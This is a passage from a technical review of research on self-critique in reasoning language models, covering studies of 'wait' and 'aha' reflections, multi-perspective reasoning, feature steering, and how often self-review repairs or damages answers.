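The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed a larger advantage, but Song withdrew that claim after finding one set of records whose origin he could not confirm. A new session with the original request scored lower than the ordinary same-session review, so starting a new session alone doesn't seem to help. This is a small study by one author, and the remaining records for the same-model reviews are transcriptions without the raw output.

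Using a different network as the judge separates it from the solver more than starting a new session does. A separate critic had already beaten self-talk in Xi's experiment. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the review study to models from other companies. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh review by Claude, but the two found partly different errors. One review from each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from the difference between the models. A lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which suggests that an independent critic helps only if it is good enough to find the errors.

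## Dialogue that appears without being trained for

The models described so far alternate between solving and judging because their developers trained them to. But self-talk also appears when developers reward only the answer and its format, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the company's reasoning models, describes the reported "aha moment" as the model becoming able to reconsider what it has already written.

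To check whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to criticise itself, researchers had to look at the model as it was before that training.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already reflected on its work fairly often. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" to introduce a new idea rather than a correction.

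Reflections were hard to count by keyword. The researchers searched for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and left out "wait" because it gave too many false positives. Even "check again" could be misleading, since one response used it for the routine step of trying the next value of k. The researchers therefore also used GPT-4o-mini to look for reflections, and combined the two methods to filter out each one's mistakes. By their count, R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing habit, though the count doesn't show whether reflecting improved the model's answers.

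Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer responses reflect better reasoning. GRPO, as DeepSeek used it, divides each response's contribution by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer, so wrong answers can grow longer without any improvement in reasoning. When the researchers removed this division and a second source of bias, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

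This probably isn't the whole explanation for R1-Zero. On the MATH questions, its correct responses averaged about 5,000 characters, compared with about 600 for the base model, and its incorrect responses averaged about 8,200, compared with about 1,000. Both grew roughly eightfold, even though the bias favors shorter correct answers. The model could still have learned to write at length on wrong answers and then done the same on right ones.

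Other work supports the main finding. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared a 1.5B Qwen base model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The base model also reflected, though much less often, and its internal activations already differed between reflective and other passages. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which the model reflected from the start of training. In another, the model learned complex self-correction without ever writing anything like "Wait, wait". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that base models develop differently under this kind of training, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

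### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote it, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. One 32B model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Openers like "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it.

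Training data had a much larger effect. Of 14 models that started from a base without the word, 13 began using it after training on reasoning texts. OLMo-3 is an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, which follows general pretraining and in this case included reasoning texts. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

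Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait" from a model's reasoning. Kou's team taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 solutions. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Reinforcement learning can change what "wait" indicates in a model that already writes it. Researchers gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, half of them with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the sound ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better sign of an error, although it also appeared slightly more often when there was no error.

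These measurements track the word "wait", and a model can check its work without using that word. But they make it hard to treat a rise in its use as proof that self-criticism has emerged in a model.

### The habits a base model starts with

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing habits, two base models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

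The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviors in the models' texts: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Verification and backtracking are close to what the critic does in self-talk. The Qwen base model already showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and as it improved during training, its verification and backtracking increased.

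To test whether these habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that contained them, fine-tuned Llama on those solutions, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When they instead fine-tuned Llama on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, it stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help.

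Solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the behaviors. When Xi's team made its self-talk data, it kept only dialogues with correct final answers. That filter may matter less when reinforcement learning follows, because the later training can correct the answers while keeping the habit of checking.

The Countdown examples might have taught Llama something specific to the game, so the researchers also continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text. They had selected this text for these behaviors and rewritten it as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again caught up with Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the behaviors improved little.

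Gandhi's team says a model needs such behaviors to make good use of longer reasoning. That fits Countdown, which is mostly trying combinations and checking them, but Kou's runs improved greatly on ordinary mathematics problems even though their outputs contained almost no reflective openers. Gandhi's team expects the useful behaviors to vary with the task.

The written checks also disappeared during training. Midway through, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without writing any assessment of them.

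### Measuring a "society of thought"

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that reasoning models write something like a conversation among several perspectives, and that this helps them reason.

The researchers collected 8,262 problems from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science, general knowledge, multi-step inference and instruction following. They compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same base: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They also tested two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for comparison. All the models had to write out their reasoning before answering.

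Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviors in each text. The last two columns show the percentage-point difference in the share of texts that contain a behavior more than once.

| Behaviour | What counts | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | The text poses a question and then answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | It moves to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
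| Conflict of perspectives | It disagrees with or corrects an earlier view | – | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | It combines conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The paper's text gives no estimate for conflict in the DeepSeek pair. Larger ordinary models didn't show more dialogue than smaller ones, but R1 showed more on harder problems.

On one chemistry problem, for example, R1 proposed a reaction it recalled, objected that the starting molecule was "not benzene", and tried other routes. V3 went through the steps without correcting itself and settled on a wrong answer as "a reasonable estimate".

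Longer texts have more room for every behavior, and reasoning models write longer texts. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted for length with a regression. Let Y be 1 if the text that model m writes for problem i contains a behavior more than once and 0 otherwise, and let L be the number of words in that text. The regression fits

$$Y_{im} = \alpha + \beta_m + \gamma \log L_{im} + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

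Here μᵢ accounts for effects specific to problem i, such as its difficulty, α is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient βₘ, listed in the table, is the difference between model m and the comparison model on the same problem at the same length. The adjustment assumes that the chance of seeing a behavior rises linearly with the logarithm of length. It is most reliable when the two models write texts of similar length, because the regression has to extrapolate when one model's texts are nearly all longer.

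These comparisons also can't show that reinforcement learning produced the dialogue. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, had supervised fine-tuning as well, and Kou's team classifies QwQ-32B as a model that learned from reasoning texts.

### Can the judge count voices?

The results depend on Gemini's counts, so Kim's team compared those counts with GPT-5.2's and a human rater's. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly. For the four conversational behaviors, Gemini's agreement with GPT-5.2 averaged 0.855. Its agreement with the human rater ranged from 0.634 for questions and answers to 0.864 for conflict.

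AI judges may be wrong about how a behavior changes over training. When Kou's team tracked how often OLMo-3 revised its work, one AI judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% of the sampled sentences over training, while human experts found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second AI judge's labels also showed a rise. This problem is less likely in the Kim team's results for verification and backtracking, because its human check of those behaviors included 50 texts from a reinforcement learning run and found close agreement.

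In a harder task, Gemini counted the perspectives in each text, described their personalities and expertise, and assigned every passage to one of them. It found five in R1's chemistry text, including a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions and a skeptical checker, but only one in V3's.

To check this, the researchers removed the speaker labels from 1,196 transcripts of human debates and merged each into a single block of text. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

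This is good evidence that Gemini can tell speakers apart when a text has several. But every debate had at least two participants, so the test doesn't show how Gemini handles one person thinking aloud and changing their mind, which is the case that matters most here. The test also didn't check the personality scores, which varied more among R1's perspectives than among V3's, especially in agreeableness and neuroticism.

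### Strengthening one feature

Dialogue and accuracy could be correlated because better models happen to write in dialogue. Kim's team therefore changed a model's internal activations as it wrote. They used an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally linked to one recognisable pattern. From 32,768 features, they chose one that activates on words like "Oh!" used to express surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the sampled passages that activated it were conversational.

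At every token, the researchers added a multiple of this feature's direction d to the activations h in one layer:

$$h' = h + s\,d$$

On 1,024 Countdown problems, the model scored 27.1% with the feature unchanged (s = 0), 54.8% with it strengthened (s = 10) and 23.8% with it weakened (s = −10). Strengthening the feature also increased all four conversational behaviors, along with verification and backtracking, and weakening it reduced them.

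The team also tried 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. The conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 points more on average. This suggests conversation is somewhat connected to performance here, but the difference is small compared with the 27.7 points from the selected feature.

The experiment shows that changing this feature changes accuracy, but it doesn't show that the dialogue caused the gain, because the feature could affect both separately. Longer output could also explain the gain. The researchers controlled for length when they counted behaviors, but they report no such control for accuracy. In their example, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it writes a short paragraph, uses numbers it wasn't given and answers wrongly. With s = 10, it tries combinations at great length until it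 finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Because these puzzles can be solved by trial and error, a model that keeps trying will solve more of them, whether or not it says "wait" between attempts.

The sizes of the changes also fit poorly with the idea that conflict explains most of the change in accuracy. At a given length, strengthening the feature added about 1.1 conflicts per text, and weakening it removed about 1.3. Accuracy changed much less evenly, rising by 27.7 points with strengthening and falling by only 3.3 with weakening. Verification also changed unevenly, rising by 5.8 instances per text and falling by 2.3, so it may explain more. A fairer test would give the steered and unsteered models the same number of tokens and make both use all of them.

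### Dialogue during and before reinforcement learning

In the second causal experiment, Kim's team trained the Qwen-2.5-3B base model on Countdown with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout training, although the reward did not favor them. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly changed. At step 40 the model listed combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", which Gemini classified as two perspectives.

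Gandhi's team had used the same base model and the same game, and had found that the model already verified and backtracked before training. The dialogue was not rewarded, but it could develop from these existing behaviors.

The researchers then tested whether it helps to fine-tune a model on dialogue before reinforcement learning. They had a larger Qwen model write solutions to the same Countdown problems both as conversations among two to four characters working together and as ordinary monologues. They fine-tuned copies of the 3B model on about 500 examples of either dialogue or monologue, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning. At step 40, the copy tuned on dialogue solved about 38% of problems, the one tuned on monologue 28%, and the untuned model 6%.

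Most of the early advantage came from fine-tuning on worked solutions of any kind, and dialogue added another ten points. With Qwen, the dialogue and monologue versions ended with almost the same accuracy, although the paper's main text says dialogue led to higher final accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was larger and lasted longer. At step 150, the dialogue version scored 40% and the monologue about 18%.

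The dialogues and monologues seem to differ in more than the number of voices. In the paper's sample dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32, and start again. The sample monologue goes straight to the right answer and confirms it. If this difference runs through the data, only the model trained on dialogues practised recovering from failed attempts. Gandhi's team had already found that examples of backtracking were enough to transform Llama's training. To separate the effect of multiple voices from the effect of this practice, researchers would need monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections.

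Copies tuned on Countdown dialogues also learned faster when the researchers trained them to recognise false political headlines, a task that has little in common with arithmetic. But here the researchers compared them with the untuned model, so the benefit might come from fine-tuning on any written reasoning. Both models in these experiments have only 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a far larger model would benefit from this initial tuning.

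### Several perspectives, one network

A text can contain several perspectives without there being several agents in the model that wrote it. One network produces every token of R1's chemistry text, and each token can draw on everything before it, so the "skeptical checker" has no information or memory that the "planner" lacks.

Evidence of separate agents would have to come from inside the network, such as a distinct internal state for each perspective that persists between its turns. Kim's team examined the activations and found that strengthening the surprise feature also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. But the labels on these features describe the text they respond to, such as informal expressions of confusion, so more varied writing would activate more of them even without separate agents. The labels were also applied broadly, with nearly half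 of the autoencoder's features counted as related to expertise.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the texts are a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining a discussion. They do claim that simulated interaction improves reasoning, and they write in their abstract that the improvement comes from this interaction and "not from extended computation alone". The training experiments moderately support this claim. The steering experiment supports it less, because extra computation could plausibly explain much of the gain.

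A simpler description, with only an actor and a critic, may cover much of what they observed. Their definition of conflict includes remarks like "Wait, that can't be right" and "No, actually", which are critiques in the ordinary sense. An actor that changes its approach and a critic that objects would produce both perspective shifts and conflicts, and nothing in the experiments requires more than these two roles.

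### A proposal to train on dialogue

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind position paper, Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should deliberately cultivate this kind of internal conversation. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children first acquire abilities by interacting with other people and only later use them on their own. By analogy, a model would learn to reason well by first having demanding conversations with other agents, then having similar ones with itself.

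They add that a model could learn more from discussing an event internally than from the raw observation, and that the quality of its private reasoning depends on the quality of the dialogues it has learned from. This last idea addresses a weakness of one-player systems, which is that telling a model to play the critic doesn't make it a good one. A model trained on agreeable conversations may become an agreeable critic of itself. Debates between separate models don't necessarily solve the problem either, because the models can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

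The paper reports no experiments of its own. For support, it cites work in which agents trained to resolve disagreements gained up to 29% over solitary reasoning. But those agents were persuading partners, so the result is indirect evidence about what happens when one model argues with itself.

Musat and colleagues specify results that would count against their idea that good reasoning is internalised social friction. One test would train some models on ordinary chains of thought and others on texts derived from disputes between agents, then compare them on unfamiliar tasks. If the first group did equally well, Musat and colleagues would give up the idea. Kim's comparison of dialogue with monologue comes close to this test, but it used the game the models had trained on. Kim's main experiment did use an unfamiliar task, but it had no monologue group. A second test would compare how quickly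 two groups of models learn when rewards are rare, with one group discussing its observations internally and the other acting on them directly.

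## How often self-critique changes the answer

Whatever the source of a model's self-criticism, its direct effect on accuracy depends on how often it changes the answer and whether the new answers are better.

Suppose a model first answers a share a of the questions correctly. On review, it repairs a share r of its wrong answers and damages a share d of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

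$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

Suppose self-critique repairs 20% of a model's wrong answers (r) and damages 3% of its right ones (d). Out of 100 questions, a model that is 80% accurate repairs 4 answers and damages 2.4, so it gains 1.6 points. A model that is 95% accurate repairs 1 and damages 2.85, so it loses 1.85 points. The rates are the same for both models, but the more accurate one has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage. Repairs and damage balance at an accuracy of r/(r + d), about 87% here, and above that level self-critique lowers accuracy.

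Before it was trained to self-correct, the Gemini model in Kumar's study corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, review improves accuracy only if fewer than about 24% of the model's first answers are right.

### Repair and damage rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for eleven models in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their "critique score" is the repair rate r, and their "confidence level" is the share of right answers that stay right after review, or 1 − d. The table shows, in percentages, some of their results on GSM8K and the break-even accuracy calculated from the two rates.

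| Model | Before review | After review | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 58 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 88 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 48.1 | 2.7 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 99 |

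Llama3-8B gains seven points and GPT-4 Turbo loses one and a half, but this doesn't make Llama3-8B the better reviewer. If it had started at 93.6%, its rates would have cost it about five points. (In practice the rates would probably change too, since a more accurate model's remaining errors tend to be on harder questions.)

A high repair rate doesn't show that a model found its mistake. Yang and colleagues got these results by asking the question again, and a model that answers inconsistently will repair some errors this way without criticising its first answer.

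Telling Llama3-8B to look for errors made its results worse. On GSM8K, its repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrected) rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while its damage rate (the share of right answers it made wrong) rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. At the model's starting accuracy, that turns a gain of seven percentage points in accuracy into a loss of about two. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates. Across three benchmarks, neither prompt improved both rates.

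Fine-tuning did somewhat better. The researchers gave Llama2-7B questions together with an earlier answer, right or wrong, and trained it to write the correct answer. When they trained it only on wrong earlier answers from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it learned to reverse whatever answer it saw, repairing 98.9% of its errors but damaging 98.7% of its right answers. Training on a mixture of right and wrong answers raised accuracy from 62.4% before review to 74.0% after it. On GSM8K, the same mixture gave a repair rate of 18.4%, compared with 17.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but cut the damage rate from 24.8% to 10.1%, so most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone.

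### After the first answer

In those experiments a user asks for the review, but reasoning models start reviewing by themselves, often after reaching an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra text achieves in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1). Another language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

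Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Over 90% of the reflections kept the answer they started from. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow a correct answer and have nothing to fix. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% at its first candidate answer to 84.7% at its final answer, which removed nearly a fifth of its errors. Whether that improvement justifies the extra tokens depends on how serious an error would be.

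Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to spot the first candidate answer as Qwen3-8B wrote it, and stopped the reasoning there. The next table compares the accuracy lost by stopping early with the gain they had observed in uninterrupted responses, both in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain from first to final answer | Loss when stopped at first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
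| AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The results agree well on average but not on individual benchmarks. Mistakes in marking the candidates are a likely reason. When people checked 426 marked candidates, they rejected about 6%, more than the average gain. If the marker misreads a correct first candidate, it counts as wrong and the later text is credited with correcting it. The small detector may also stop a response before the model has really answered. The average effect of three or four points seems fairly solid, but these results don't show which kinds of problem benefit most.

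The models don't seem to reflect more on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.3 candidate answers per response on MATH500 and 3.7 on the harder 2024 AIME. A second detector predicted from the question alone whether reflection would help and, if so, let the model reach a third candidate. This reduced the average loss only from 3.8 to 2.9 points.

### Checks within the solution

Counting only the text after the first answer leaves out criticism of earlier steps, which Xi's self-talk data was meant to teach. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whole responses from four reasoning models, using GPT-5 to label each step. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total. GPT-5 then divided these into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which verify a result already in the response.

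About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The other 5% to 15% found an error, compared with 2% in Kang's study. The two studies count different things, but it would make sense for checks to find more errors while the solution is still unfinished.

Long and colleagues measured the value of rechecks by suppressing them. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, the system inserted a sentence in the model's voice that began "This result does not require further checking". Across five benchmarks, suppressing all detected rechecks lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, and shortened responses by 11% to 13%. Rechecking may help slightly more than these results show, because the models sometimes started checking again despite the inserted sentence.

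The researchers then tried to suppress only the useless checks. They collected 10,000 earlier rechecks, labeled by whether each had corrected anything. When the model began a new one, the system retrieved the 30 most similar cases and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Responses became 8% to 9% shorter, and accuracy changed by +0.5, −0.9 and +0.6 points for the three models. The accuracy differences could easily be noise, but the results suggest that many checks can be removed without much loss if the useful ones are kept.

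A check that finds no error can still be reasonable, because it isn't known in advance which results are wrong. Most checks by a competent solver will therefore confirm the result. But some checks appear wasteful, because past experience with similar calculations can be used to predict, to some degree, which ones will find nothing.

### Scoring individual steps

Suppressing checks measures their combined effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, cut the response off there, and made the model answer immediately. If the step matters, the changed numbers should make the model less likely to give its original answer.

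A single test of this kind can miss a step that merely repeats what earlier steps established, so the researchers run it twice, the second time with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. Write s for the original step and s′ for the altered one, C for the original earlier steps and C′ for the altered ones, and y* for the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. The True-Thinking Score is

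$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 and then writes "Check: 340 + 68 = 408". If the earlier steps are left intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 408 only from 99% to 98%, because those steps already contain the answer. If the earlier numbers are altered, the probability of 408 might be 50% with the original check and 10% with the altered one. The score averages the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.2. If altering the check barely changed the probability in either case, the score would be near zero even though the check is correct.

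The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer. Some decorative steps were self-checks, but most were ordinary intermediate calculations, so the problem extends beyond self-criticism.

The model mostly kept its accuracy when it had to answer without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. This is good evidence that the score reflects how much a step matters to the answer.

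Still, a low score doesn't prove that a step had no influence. Because the model must answer immediately, the test can't detect a remark that would have changed its reasoning over the next thousand tokens. The test also works by changing numbers, which suits calculations better than comments such as "this approach won't work". Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe that may miss some causal pathways.

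In one of their experiments, they took cases in which altered earlier steps misled the model despite a correct self-check afterward. They then shifted the model's activations on the words of the check, in a direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. The checks contained usable information, but whether the model used it depended on an internal state that isn't visible in the text.

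### Changes of strategy

Reasoning models routinely recheck their work. The "aha moment" of popular accounts is a change of approach partway through a solution. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched over a million responses for such changes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B using GRPO, and sampled responses at regular intervals during training. The 1.5B model did mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid, while the two larger models did only mathematics. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained a change of approach.

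About 6.31% did. For the 1.5B model, responses with a change of strategy were right 2.6% of the time, and the others 16.4%. That comparison is misleading, however, because about five sixths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The separate results are more informative:

| Task (1.5B model) | Responses with a change (%) | Accuracy with a change (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
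|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model changes strategy more often on problems that are hard for it. Comparing only attempts at the same problem reduces the mathematics gap from 18 points to about 8. The crossword advantage falls to about 3 points and is no longer statistically significant.

This evidence shows that changing strategy rarely turns these models' failing attempts into successful ones. Even the remaining gap doesn't show that the changes are "generally harmful", as the paper calls them, because a model is more likely to change strategy when an attempt is going badly, and such attempts would often have failed anyway.

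The models are also small and lightly trained. During training, the 1.5B model's MATH-500 accuracy rose only from 31% to 35%, and the 7B model's from 61.6% to 66.4%. A model that has hardly improved may not have learned when to change course. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they report changes in at most 0.25% of its responses in one place and 4.96% in another. In the second set of figures, R1 solved only 54% of the problems when it kept its strategy, while a later version of R1 scored 98.4% on MATH-500 in Kang's study. Their set-up probably didn't let R1 reason as it normally does.

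Reconsidering helped the model more when the researchers prompted it than when the model did so on its own. The researchers ran every question a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. This figure covers all 320,000 samples, although the paper's introduction links it to high uncertainty. The gains were larger among the fifth of samples where the model was least certain about its next word. When the model changed strategy on its own in uncertain cases, there was no reliable benefit.

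The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 8.41 points. It corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. The model gained because two thirds of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 66% accuracy would lose about seven points. The main comparison didn't include a second pass without the cue to reconsider, so it's unclear how much the cue contributed beyond the second attempt itself.

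### Switching answers and revising the reasoning

Mathematics suits self-critique because a model can often check a result by calculation. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with many acceptable answers. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where an obvious answer is wrong and a little thought gives the right one. The models couldn't reuse questions from the existing test. Three language models judged the questions, and each of the eight models then explained its failures and tried again.

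The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. This gain isn't directly comparable to the smaller ones in mathematics, because the researchers retried only the questions that the judges had rejected, which made the damage rate zero by design. Even when told which questions had failed, the models repaired only about 27% of them.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly wrote that it wasn't part of the test, and on the second attempt defended and submitted the same riddle.

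Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as having the model write itself keywords or instructions first. Having it explain the failure worked better on average, but the advantage wasn't significant for six of the eight models, so much of the gain seems to come from trying again. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A critique can also improve the reasoning without changing the answer, or vice versa. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that encode a word or phrase. One shows the letters M and A inside a large E, and the answer is Maine ("M, A in E"). Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then decided to sound the letters out carefully and found Maine. The benchmark counts this as a substantive revision because the model changed its interpretation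 based on evidence in the picture. Soon afterwards the model wrote "Let us reconsider" and reached Maine again by the same route, which the benchmark doesn't count as a substantive revision.

Among eleven recent models, the share of reconsiderations that were substantive ranged from 15% for Kimi K2.6 to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guo and colleagues also compared each model's first preferred answer with its final one when both were visible. The last column of the table shows the share of improved interpretations that a model found but did not keep.

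| Model | First answer right (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | Net gain (points) | Improvements not kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 24.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 32.9 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6 | 15.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 60.2 |

All eleven models scored higher after self-critique, by 0.6 to 11.4 points, though the gain was statistically significant for only four. MiniMax M3 made right answers wrong at nearly three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, but its score still rose because so few of its first answers were right.

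The last column describes a failure that accuracy alone can't reveal, in which a model finds a better interpretation and then drops it. Doubao dropped 653 of the 1,084 better interpretations it found. Even when responses explicitly noted a conflict between the answer and the evidence, 33% to 67% of them, depending on the model, never reached a successful revision.

The researchers suspected that the earlier reasoning was keeping the models from correcting their answers, so they removed it in cases where a model had identified a conflict but had a wrong answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept its wrong answer 25% of the time instead of 57%, but the share of cases in which it reached the right answer rose only from 10% to 18%. Qwen 3.8 Max showed the same pattern. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors when the original answer had been correct. Song's comparison of fresh and same-session reviews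 had a similarly modest result.

A major limitation of these findings is that the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and studied the reasoning those models wrote on request. The models may revise more effectively when they reason in their usual way. Language models also did most of the labeling, and two of them agreed only fairly well on which events were substantive.

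### How reflection can help without changing an answer

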